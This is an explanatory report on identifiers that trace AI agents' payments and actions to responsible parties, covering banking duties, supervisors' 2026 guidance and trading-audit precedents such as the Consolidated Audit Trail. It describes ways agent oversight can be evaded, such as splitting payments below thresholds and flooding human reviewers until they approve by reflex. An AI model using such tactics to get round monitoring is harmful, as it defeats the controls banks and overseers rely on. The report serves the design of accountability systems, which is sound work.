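# Agent Identifiers: Tracing AI Agents' Actions to Responsible Parties, and the Cost to Privacy

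## What an agent identifier is and what it is for

An agent identifier is a unique code that accompanies what an AI agent sends or does, so that a bank, a merchant or an authority can find out which system acted and who is responsible for it. Aircraft have tail numbers and cars have number plates for similar reasons. Researchers proposed an equivalent for AI agents in January 2024, and most schemes for implementing one date from 2025 and 2026.

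A hypothetical payment shows why agent identifiers are needed. A small firm does its purchasing through an AI agent run by a commercial company. That agent creates a second agent to handle payments, and the second agent sends $48,000 to a supplier that turns out to be fraudulent. The firm's bank now has to work out which system sent the instruction and who is responsible for it.

The bank knows whose account the money left because the law requires it to check its customers' identities. But the account holder's name doesn't show who or what made the payment. An employee might have entered it, the purchasing agent or the payment agent might have sent it, or an outsider might have taken over one of the agents. If the payment agent alone is at fault, the bank can block it and leave the firm's account open. If the company that runs the agent is at fault, its other customers may be losing money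 in the same way.

### The parties and the codes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or sending requests, with little human supervision. A 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines agents as software that performs tasks autonomously. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates to do part of its task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that agents would benefit from creating specialised sub-agents wherever these were cheap and fast to make, and notes that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. Sub-agents have since become a selling point. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the maker of one model, Kimi K2.5, advertising swarms of up to 100 of them.

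An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own user and history of interaction. A single chat session is roughly one instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that copies of the same system can behave quite differently because users instruct them differently, an attacker may hijack only one, or one may malfunction. If one copy misbehaves, a bank that can identify only the underlying system has to choose between blocking every customer who uses it and blocking nobody. In the invented case, the purchasing agent and the payment agent are separate instances, even if both run on the same model.

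The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer runs it and serves it to users. They can be different companies, as when Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products. The deployer is the natural party to attach an identifier because it already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no deployer, so a scheme that relies on deployers would not cover their agent.

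The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whom the law can hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents are not legal entities, so an agent cannot be the principal. Only a human being or a company can answer for the $48,000, and more than one may have to. Besides the employee who used the agent, the paper mentions the manager who reviewed its actions and the corporation that employs them both.

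As for the code itself, the identifier is only the string that refers to the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* has a simple format for it: one part that all copies of a system share, followed by a part unique to the instance. Such a string is about as informative as a tail number is to someone with no access to aviation records. Its value comes from attributes, meaning any information linked to the identifier, such as the deployer's name or past incidents. For a first attempt Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three:

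- a system card, which is the developer's published description of the system
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the identifiers of any agents that created this one, or that it created

The bank in the invented case would most want the family links, since they lead from the payment agent up to the purchasing agent.

A registry is a database where others can use an identifier to look up such information. A credential is a statement about an agent or its principal, digitally signed so that others can check it. For example, the deployer might sign a statement that a particular agent acts for the small firm and may spend up to $5,000 at a time.

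### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a message, the signer runs it and the private key through an algorithm that produces the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. If someone changes $4,800 in the message to $48,000 after it is signed, the check fails.

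According to NIST's glossary, a digital signature protects authenticity and integrity and provides non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot easily disown the signature later. It does not provide confidentiality, so anyone who gets hold of a signed message can still read it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the US federal standard, explains that the recipient can use a signature as evidence before a third party, as a bank in a dispute over $48,000 would need to do. But the signature shows only that somebody used the private key, and a thief with a copy can sign just as convincingly as the owner. The key can be tied to a named company only if someone trustworthy has vouched for the connection.

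Identification is the claim to be a particular agent, authentication is the check on that claim, for instance by verifying a signature, and authorisation concerns what the agent may do. The payment agent could identify itself correctly, pass authentication, and still have had no authority to send $48,000 to a supplier the firm had never used. An agent tricked by a fraudster's instructions will also pass authentication, because it is the genuine agent. An identifier on its own therefore stops very little fraud, but it makes the other checks possible and gives an investigator a starting point.

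### The two links in a trace

A trace links an action to an agent, and the agent to its principal. Either link can fail separately, so Chan and colleagues treat them as separate pieces of infrastructure in the 2025 paper. Agent identifiers link the action to the agent. Linking the agent to its principal, which they call identity binding, involves authenticating a person's or company's identity and then connecting that identity to the agent or to its actions. The principal's name need not become public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if a dispute requires it.

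If the bank can connect the payment to an agent but can't connect the agent to anyone, it can block the code, but the fraudster can come back tomorrow with a new one. If the bank can connect the payment to the small firm but not to a particular agent, the firm has to accept the blame or contest it, though no one can reconstruct what happened. Banks today are closer to this second case, because customer checks and account logins already attribute an agent's payments to the account holder.

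Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, use "thin" identity to mean tying every AI action to a human principal. They compare it to the know-your-customer rules that tie financial transactions to identifiable people. They open with a fictional case in which thin identity fails. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet, and three months later two FBI agents ask him about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The small AI agents that surveyed nearby networks no longer exist. One of the routing decisions came from an agent that gave a plausible name and build number, but no company recognises it. They conclude that thin identity is harder than it sounds because it requires telling agents apart; otherwise one agent's act is attributed to another agent's principal. They also want a "thick" identity that would let the law sanction AI agents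 directly, but finding out who should answer for a payment doesn't require that.

### Why existing codes fall short

Computers already exchange plenty of identifying codes, and a new one has to justify itself against them. *IDs for AI Systems* includes a comparison with nine existing systems, among them API tokens, user accounts and watermarks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds IP addresses and OAuth tokens. Applied to the invented payment, the main objections look like this:

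| Existing code | What it picks out | Where the trace breaks |
|---|---|---|
| IP address (a device's or network's address on the internet) | An internet connection | The address can change, and several users can share it |
| API key (a secret string that a program presents to an online service) | A user or device, at one service | The bank cannot match the key to what the same agent did elsewhere |
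| OAuth token (a permission that a user grants to an application) | A grant of access, at one service | Nothing connects the payment agent to the purchasing agent that created it |
| User account | A customer | All of the firm's agents look the same |
| Watermark (a hidden pattern in AI-generated content) | The AI origin of a text, image or recording | The pattern carries no information about which system made it |

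The main problem with keys and tokens is their limited scope. They work well enough between one customer and one service, but the hypothetical fraud involves at least a deployer, a bank and a supplier. They also don't help when two agents deal with each other, which matters if the fraudulent supplier has its own agent. Having each agent state its name in its requests would not help either, because an attacker can use the same name.

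A payment instruction is a short structured message, so it lacks the room that a picture or an essay has for a watermark's hidden pattern. Chan and colleagues presented agent identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks because an identifier can cover an agent's use of outside services as well as its text, images and audio. People can also remove or forge watermarks with relatively simple processing, according to the November 2025 update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

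Investigators may be able to trace an agent even without an identifier. In one scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, a user sets up an agent that creates sub-agents, possibly through several deployers, to make scam phone calls. Identifiers would let police follow the links between agents and their sub-agents back to the original agent and its user, but without them police could still ask internet providers to track the IP addresses, perhaps with a warrant. Chan and colleagues concede that identifiers might only save time in this case. For a bank, the time saved could be most of the value, since money is harder to recover once it has moved on through other accounts. The case for identifiers therefore rests on how much faster and cheaper they make a trace, which has to be measured.

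### From proposal to experiment

The idea of agent identifiers appeared in January 2024 in *Visibility into AI Agents*, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to keep track of agents. The paper explained that designers of any scheme must decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only signals that some agent was involved. In an example from finance, a regulator who received reports of a scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a record about the agent, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues wanted more study before anyone built such a system, particularly of the risks to privacy and of the power it might concentrate.

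*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 and worked out the version for individual instances. It recommended "limited experimentation", chiefly where an agent can have a large effect on the world, such as by moving money or contacting people. Even there, Chan and colleagues would have services slow down agents without identifiers rather than shut them out. In January 2025 *Infrastructure for AI Agents* separated the identifier from identity binding and from certification, which covers checkable claims about how an agent behaves. It left some large questions open, including when an identifier should link to information about the user at all. It also noted that an identifier is useless until other parties recognise it, which complicates adoption.

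Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the first author of all three papers, and several co-authors appear on more than one. The papers are therefore better read as one proposal developed in increasing detail than as three independent endorsements. They rely on scenarios and analogies and report no trials. Official work was at an early stage in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It sought comments on a possible NIST project and set no requirements. Such efforts change quickly, and *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from that April, cautions that the standards and products it cites may have changed or disappeared by the time it is read.

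### What identifiers would have to achieve

Identifiers have three purposes in the proposal. The first is to let a party check whom it is dealing with beforehand. The bank could look up the payment agent before releasing the $48,000, and hold the money if no deployer vouched for the agent. The second is to attribute an action afterwards, as in the scam-call scenario. The third is to let someone intervene while harm is still occurring. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions and disrupts many online services at once. Each service sees only the disruption to itself, but because they all report the same identifier, the deployer can recognise the pattern and stop the agent.

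All three depend on other people's cooperation. The deployer may ignore the reports. A fraudster can choose a deployer that issues no identifiers, or run an agent without one. Attribution and intervention also require somebody to keep records that connect agents to users, and those records create a privacy risk.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes what an investigator needs to know in nearly the same terms as the bank's question: which system was responsible, and under whose authority it was acting. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to tell whether identifiers and related schemes would prove effective or practical at scale. They cited concerns about implementation cost, compatibility with existing systems, and resistance to tampering and circumvention. To pass this fairly demanding test, a scheme has to link the $48,000 to a responsible party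 even when somebody has tried to prevent it, using systems that banks and deployers already run, and at a price they would pay.

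## What banks and financial supervisors need to know about an agent

The first step in designing an agent identifier, before choosing a technology, is to list the information it must provide. Most of that list follows from banks' existing legal duties to identify their customers, monitor transactions and justify disputed payments. Lawmakers wrote those duties with human customers in mind. The duties still apply when an agent sends the instruction, but several become harder to carry out.

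The financial industry uses the term "know your agent", modelled on the know-your-customer rules, for checks that establish what an agent is, who is responsible for it and what it may do. Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, sums these up in three questions: who is the agent, whom does it belong to, and who authorised it?

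Longer lists add supervision after the first check. Zor Gorelov of the consultancy Klaros Group argues in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that banks should also assess an agent's risks and keep monitoring its behaviour. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises a similar proposal from Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure. Bian and Ayers lead technology companies that stand to gain from new checks, and none of these lists has legal force. But the lists share the same core questions, and a designer can start from those.

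### What changes in each existing duty

Customer due diligence is the duty to verify who a customer is and to understand what the account is for. The small firm remains the customer after it hands its purchasing to an agent, but the bank needs a way to link the two. This requires the deployer's name, the limits the firm set, and evidence that the firm appointed the agent. Gorelov suggests that US rules on money laundering and sanctions might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer, though this is a consultant's reading, not a regulator's.

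Even a thorough check of the agent doesn't help if the customer is fake. In a *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, Stephen T warns that criminals can run agents under stolen or made-up identities. The agent then passes verification even though the person supposedly answerable for it doesn't exist. The response draws on Stephen T's two decades in fraud detection and compliance.

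Transaction monitoring compares payments with what the bank expects from the customer. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that existing fraud models rely on patterns of human behaviour. Gorelov gives the example of a consumer who tells an assistant to move anything above $2,000 from her current account into savings every day. Daily transfers of odd amounts might look suspicious if a person made them, but they are routine for such an agent. If the bank knows that an agent sent a payment, it can compare the payment with that agent's past behaviour instead. The payment agent in the invented case has no past behaviour because the purchasing agent had only just created it, so the bank would have to look at the purchasing agent's record.

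When a bank suspects fraud or money laundering, it files a suspicious activity report with the authorities (in the United States, a bureau of the Treasury). If those reports included the agent's identifier and its deployer, investigators could notice the same agent at several banks. Stephen T describes activity that looks low-risk to each institution but high-risk in total. He also expects networks of agents to move stolen money through chains of accounts in seconds, where human accomplices take days. US banks have normally had 30 days to file a report, so including an identifier will probably help investigators find a culprit more than it helps them recover the $48,000. The reports are also confidential, so a bank that questions a deployer about an agent must avoid revealing that it has filed a report.

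Sanctions screening means checking the parties to a payment against government lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with. The agent's code doesn't help with this, so the bank needs the legal names of the principal and the payee. An agent can also choose a supplier and commit the firm to a purchase within seconds, so a bank that screens only when the payment arrives may find that the contract already exists. Stephen T therefore asks the FSB to address when screening should happen relative to the agent's actions.

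Existing rules are hardest to apply to disputes over unauthorised payments. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, most payment regimes require that a payment order trace back to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. A customer gives that instruction by clicking "pay", but one who tells an AI agent to buy the latest book on some topic at the best price authorises a range of possible payments without naming the seller, amount or date. If the agent then misdirects the money by mistake, it is hard to tell under existing rules whether the payment was unauthorised or the customer was negligent.

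In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. Gorelov warns that banks may not be liable under it for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes. Regulation E wouldn't cover the small firm anyway, because it protects only consumers. The firm's claim would rest on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law, under which much depends on whether the firm and the bank had agreed on a reasonable security procedure and whether the bank followed it.

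If the bank already held the deployer's signed statement of the $5,000 limit, the firm could argue that the bank should have stopped a $48,000 payment. That argument depends on which version of the statement was in force at the moment of payment, so somebody has to keep the old versions. Stephen T proposes testing such records by whether the bank can show, after a dispute, who authorised what, within which limits, and what the agent did, to a standard that survives independent examination. The deployer's word alone wouldn't be enough, because the deployer may be the party at fault.

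### A bank's own agents and its customers' agents

Financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised two different problems with AI agents on 16 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). One was how a bank remains accountable for the agents it deploys, and the other was how it can tell whether agents acting for customers have authority to move money.

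A bank can choose the model behind its own agent, read its logs, restrict its tools and switch it off. To identify its agents, it mostly needs good records that give each agent a number, name the person responsible for it and list what it may do. Banks may still be bad at this. Stephen T cites a 2026 survey by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer in which 34% of 230 US banking professionals said the area of AI risk their institution was least prepared for was procedures for shutting down a model.

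The bank has almost none of these controls over a customer's agent. It sees a payment message, may never have heard of the deployer, and can at most refuse the payment or cut off the agent's access. A number from the bank's own inventory doesn't help, because companies other than the issuer have to be able to interpret the identifier. Suppliers have this problem too. PYMNTS describes one that receives an order from a purchasing agent and can't verify whether the agent is legitimate, is within its limits or is impersonating a real buyer.

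One payment can involve both kinds of agent. If the bank's own agent screens outgoing payments and wrongly clears the $48,000, an investigator would need to identify the firm's payment agent and the bank's screening agent separately, because the bank may have to bear some of the loss.

### What supervisors asked for in 2026

The duties already described are binding, but the international bodies and officials who spoke about agents in 2026 mostly offered advice, which varied in influence.

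Davidovic and Tourpe published their note in April, and it gives their own views, not the IMF's. They point out that an AI agent can respond differently to the same request, whereas payment systems have to follow fixed rules. They would therefore separate the agent that proposes a payment from the rule-based controls that authorise it, and both from the system that moves the money. Identity checks on the agent would be part of the authorisation controls. They also want regulators to consider the implications of know-your-agent requirements, which would link verifiable identities for financial bots to legal entities, but they do not recommend a particular rule.

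The FSB came closer to asking for identifiers in June, when it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report that sets out 12 practices for financial firms. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB wanted firms to assign and document an individual identifier for each agent. Firms should also decide which actions an agent may never take and which require human approval. One reason is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, so it is impractical for staff to watch every decision in real time. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB as warning that the risks can "materialise at great speed".

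A bank could ignore these practices without breaking a law, because FSB decisions aren't binding. The FSB also said in its June press release that the practices are not meant to set an international standard. They could still become hard to ignore. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence how supervisors work, and a supervisor can ask a bank why it has no list of its agents.

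The FSB lists more than 100 responses, including those from JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard. Stephen T's response is one practitioner's opinion and offers scenarios rather than data, but it points to a serious gap. The FSB had treated agents largely as tools that banks deploy and had said much less about outside agents acting for customers. If banks number only their own agents, nobody can use those numbers to trace the $48,000 to the firm's payment agent. Stephen T also wanted the FSB to move several controls on agents, including the link to an accountable person or company, from its case studies into the practices themselves.

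The FSB has since published its final report, as a notice from the Bank of Japan confirms. In October, Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) that the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 2 September, members of the US House Financial Services Committee pressed Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment. Circle's Heath Tarbert argued that agents require programmable payment systems that operate around the clock. The members' questions create no duties for banks. Faster settlement would leave banks less time to check an agent, so it is hard to consider identity controls separately from payment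 speed.

Some officials are wary of adding to the burden on banks. In a July speech, Michelle Bowman, who is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and chairs the FSB committee behind the June report, favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026). Anyone who wants identifiers on all agent payments, including the $10 ones, will have to explain why that isn't excessive.

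### Which payments should carry an identifier

A rule could cover every payment an agent sends, only those above a certain amount, or only those in risky categories. A threshold by amount is the obvious compromise because it avoids both the cost and the loss of privacy for small payments. Regulators have used such thresholds for decades. US rules, for instance, require banks to pass on the sender's name and account number with transfers of $3,000 or more.

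But people split payments to stay below thresholds. US law makes it a crime to break up cash deposits so that the bank won't have to report them. Software can split a payment instantly, without the repeated trips to a bank that splitting cash takes.

Suppose, hypothetically, that only payments of $10,000 or more need an identifier. The payment agent could send the fraudulent supplier five payments of $9,600 instead of one of $48,000, and none would carry an identifier. The agent would need 17 payments if the threshold were $3,000 and 49 if it were $1,000, but the extra payments would cost almost nothing.

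The bank could add up the firm's payments to each supplier over a day. The second payment would then take the total to $19,200, and the last four would need a code. The fraudster could avoid this by using five suppliers or sending one payment a day. Counting everything that leaves the account in a month would cover both tactics, but it would exempt few active businesses. A firm that pays 40 suppliers $600 each, for example, would cross $10,000 on its 17th payment.

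Even a monthly total would miss a fraud that runs through the deployer. If an attacker takes over the agents of five firms, each with a different bank, and has each agent send $9,600, every bank sees one payment below the threshold. Connecting the five payments requires knowing that agents from the same deployer sent them, but payments below the threshold don't carry the code that would show this. A threshold can be a reasonable way to choose which payments to examine, but it is a poor way to choose which ones carry a code.

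Risk categories work better. A rule could require a code on any payment to a new payee, any transfer abroad, and any payment from an agent created that day. The first $9,600 payment would then need a code regardless of its size, because the firm had never used that supplier. A patient fraudster could have the agent send $20 one month earlier so that the supplier no longer counted as new, but that payment would also carry a code and give an investigator a starting point. The drawback is complexity, since banks and deployers would all have to apply the same definitions.

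Covering every agent payment is simpler, and software can easily attach a short code to each one. The main objection is privacy, because small payments reveal a lot about how people live. Chan and colleagues also advise experimenting first where agents can have large effects, which counts against starting with every payment. Even a universal rule would be hard to enforce, because an agent that logs in with its user's password looks to the bank like the user.

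Separate rules for who carries a code and what the bank does with it would resolve much of this disagreement. Every agent payment could carry a code that reveals little by itself. Software would automatically check that the code is genuine and the agent's authority is current, and the bank would look up the parties behind the code only when the amount or risk justified it. Stephen T recommends an automatic check of this kind at or near the moment of payment, because an agent's credentials, software or instructions can change after the bank first approves it.

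Human approval could then be reserved for the largest or riskiest payments. Davidovic and Tourpe support using thresholds for this, but note that waiting for a person could leave other payments short of funds. Splitting a payment gets around these thresholds too. Ten payments of $4,800 would each stay within the firm's own $5,000 limit but add up to $48,000, so a limit has to cover totals as well as single payments. Stephen T adds that fraudsters could flood reviewers with harmless requests until the reviewers approve everything by reflex.

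Putting a code on every agent payment, with more checks as risk rises, looks like the best of these options for business accounts. The case is weaker for consumers and depends on how much the code reveals and to whom.

### The questions to settle first

To meet its duties for the invented payment, the bank needs answers to nine questions. Different parties hold the answers and need them at different times, so a single code or database is unlikely to be enough.

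| Question | Data needed | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent or a person send the instruction? | A code for the instance, attached to the payment | The firm's bank | Before it releases the payment |
| Which customer does the agent act for? | A record that links the agent to a verified customer | The firm's bank | When the customer connects the agent, and after any change |
| What may the agent do? | A signed statement of its limits, permitted payees and expiry date | The firm's bank and the supplier | Before an order or payment goes through |
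| Is that authority still valid? | The current status of the agent's credentials and instructions | The firm's bank | At the moment of payment |
| Who can stop the agent? | The deployer's name and an emergency contact | The bank's fraud team | As soon as it suspects fraud |
| Which agent created this one? | The parent agent's identifier | The bank's fraud team and investigators | When a payment looks unusual, and after a loss |
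| Is any party under sanctions? | The legal names of the principal and the payee | The banks on both sides | Before the money moves |
| Has the same agent appeared in other suspicious payments? | A code that stays the same across banks, or an authority that can match different codes | The authority that receives suspicious activity reports | After reports arrive from more than one bank |
| Who authorised what, and what did the agent do? | Dated records that outsiders can check, including old versions of the limits | The firm, the bank and possibly a court | During a dispute, perhaps years later |

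## What identifiers for trading algorithms and traders have shown

Financial regulators have used such codes for more than a decade. Software sends a large share of orders on stock and futures exchanges, and when something goes wrong, the authorities want to know which program was responsible and who was running it. European and Indian rules require a code for the algorithm, while American rules mostly identify the trader or customer.

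### Codes for algorithms

An investment firm in the EU that trades a share or a bond must report the trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, the report must identify the person or algorithm inside the firm responsible for the trade. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/590, provide two fields for this, one for the decision to buy or sell and one for execution, which includes choices such as where to send the order. The firm enters a national identity number for a person and a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm. If a fund manager decides to buy and a program then splits the order among three exchanges, the first field holds the manager's number and the second holds the program's code.

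The firm creates the identifier itself, subject to conditions in Article 8. Each set of code or trading strategy that constitutes an algorithm must have its own identifier, regardless of what the algorithm trades or where. The firm must use that identifier consistently for the algorithm or version, and can't reuse a retired algorithm's identifier for a new one.

These conditions guarantee uniqueness only within one firm. If a software company sells the same program to ten firms, the regulator may receive ten unrelated codes and be unable to tell from them that ten malfunctions share a cause. The decision field covers only decisions made inside the firm, with its own money or for clients who have given it discretion. When a private client's software makes the decision and the broker only carries out the order, the field doesn't identify that software. The FSB's draft practices left a similar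 gap for customers' agents.

The EU rules have applied since January 2018. A 2024 amendment to the regulation called for revised reporting standards, but the EU's markets authority paused work on them in 2025 while it looked for ways to simplify financial reporting as a whole.

Germany started earlier and went further. Its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 led exchanges to require their members, from April 2014, to flag every order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The duty is now in section 16 of the German Exchange Act, and EU law has extended it to trading venues across the bloc. Flagging orders as well as completed trades makes the records much more useful to investigators. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to mislead others and cancels them before anyone can accept, so most of the evidence is in cancelled orders, which records of completed trades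 leave out.

India's rule comes closest to the problem of AI agents because it covers private individuals. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India required brokers to tag retail customers' algorithmic orders with an identifier issued by the exchange. Algorithms must be registered with the exchange through the broker, and companies that sell algorithms whose logic the customer can't see must also register as research analysts. People who write their own programs need to register them only if they exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. The rule was due to start in August 2025, but the regulator delayed it and set April 2026 for full compliance. It is too recent to have produced much evidence.

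### Identifying large traders

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, requires brokers to identify traders with large positions. When a customer's position in a market such as corn futures reaches a set number of contracts at the end of a day, the broker must report it to the CFTC and file a form on who owns and controls the account. The CFTC can ask the trader for more detail and add together accounts at different brokers that the same person controls. It says the reported positions usually make up 70 to 90% of all open contracts in a market, so it can monitor most of the market without identifying every trader.

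A threshold on positions is harder to evade than one on payments, because splitting a purchase into fifty orders leaves the final position unchanged. But it misses firms that trade all day and hold nothing at the close, as many high-frequency firms do. In 2013 the CFTC therefore added reports on accounts that trade heavily within a day. A 2024 amendment updated the format and data fields of the position reports but kept the basic approach.

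The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gives each large trader a number. Anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register and give the number to their brokers. Brokers are also supposed to watch for large traders who haven't registered. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) cites an objection from the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, that this monitoring can't work because brokers don't know what their customers trade elsewhere. Five banks that each saw one $9,600 payment from the same deployer's agents would have the same problem.

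### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most ambitious of these systems is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options. For decades, regulators who wanted to know about a trade sent brokers a paper questionnaire called a blue sheet. An electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s, and separate order records for Nasdaq shares and for options came later. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single system. They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

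Exchanges and brokers report when a customer places an order, when one firm passes it to another, and when somebody changes, cancels or executes it. The order has a code at each step. The CAT links these codes in what its plan calls a "daisy chain" and gives the whole sequence one code. If a small broker passes an order to a large one, which splits it between two exchanges, an investigator can follow both pieces back to the customer's account.

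A chain of agents and sub-agents needs a similar record. In the invented case, it would show the firm's request to the purchasing agent, the creation of the payment agent, and the instruction to the bank. But the bank could use it to stop the payment only if it were available faster than CAT data. Firms reporting to the CAT get time to correct their reports, and regulators receive the final version six trading days after the trade.

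### How the customer codes work

One person can have accounts at several brokers, so the CAT also gives each customer a code that is the same at all of them. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains how the system does this without holding anyone's Social Security number. The broker transforms the number into another value and sends only that value to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from its other reports. That part transforms the value again to produce the customer code, which the broker never learns. A Social Security number produces the same code whichever broker transforms it, so regulators can tell when trades through different brokers came from one customer.

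The code is only as reliable as the number used to generate it. A foreign customer might show a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another, and end up with two codes. The SEC acknowledges that this could make it harder to see the full extent of that person's trading.

The CAT originally held names as well, although in a separate database from the trades. The SEC removed personal details in stages:

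| Date | Personal details that brokers had to report |
|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers, and Social Security or taxpayer numbers |
| March 2020 | Names, addresses and years of birth |
| February 2025 | None of these for individuals with a US Social Security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | None of these for anyone, including foreign individuals and companies; the operator is to delete the details it already holds |

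The first two reductions began as exemptions, and the January 2026 amendment made them permanent. The SEC said it granted the 2025 relief because attackers had become more sophisticated and regulators had another fairly efficient way to learn a customer's name. Each customer code links to the codes that brokers use for their own accounts, so an investigator can ask the broker who the customer is.

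Regulators can therefore still trace traders, but more slowly, because firms have ten business days to answer an electronic blue-sheet request. Somebody who steals the CAT's records no longer gets a list of names with them. This arrangement is probably the most useful precedent for agent identifiers, because it shows that a code can connect a person's activity across many firms while the name stays with the firm that already has it.

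### The objections over privacy and hacking

The American Securities Association, a trade group, has led the opposition to the CAT's collection of personal data, which it argued violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the association's president, Chris Iacovella, calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to warrantless government surveillance and attacks by foreign states.

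Encryption and stronger logins may keep hackers out of the CAT, but they don't prevent surveillance by officials who are allowed to use it. The CAT's rules already limit access by role, require logs of what users do and restrict them to regulatory purposes. Even so, the SEC asked the public in April 2026 what further controls would stop someone at the agency or an exchange from targeting a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". A registry of AI agents would raise the same question about whoever runs it.

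The dispute continued after the names were removed. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported that an inspector general's investigation into leaked SEC case files gave the association a new argument in July 2026. The case files are separate from the CAT's database, but the leak made it harder for the SEC to promise that data would be safe. By then the CAT no longer required names, so calls to strip it of retail investors' identifiers were aimed at the codes. This worry is reasonable, because a code that follows someone through every broker can reveal a lot even without a name.

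### Cost, lawsuits and the 2026 overhaul

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. The original plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

At that volume, $248 million is about $1.60 per million events, excluding what brokers spend on their own reporting. The total is high because the CAT collects so many records and then has to store, link and correct them. According to figures the Financial Information Forum cited to the SEC, the customer database accounted for about $35.5 million of the 2025 budget, and removing personal details was projected to save $12 million.

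Cheaper storage and looser processing deadlines helped bring the 2025 budget down to about $188 million by that November. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. In December 2025 the system's operating company proposed further changes that would save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten. The SEC has since allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old, which saves money but may leave investigators without evidence when they open a case more than three years after the trades.

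In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 model for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), in a case brought by the American Securities Association. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* says the court ruled this way mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. The exchanges kept the system running with reserve money they had already collected. The SEC then approved a two-year model that splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. A new challenge reached the same court in March 2026.

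A separate class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February 2026 the judge agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July. The Eleventh Circuit's decision was about funding, so it didn't settle whether such a database is an unreasonable search.

In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked whether to eliminate the CAT and develop a different audit trail, as Katten notes. The agency received hundreds of comments, and in August its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced that it would restructure the system, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026). SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, had asked for much the same thing. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames flaws in funding and governance for "insular decision making" and large cost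 overruns.

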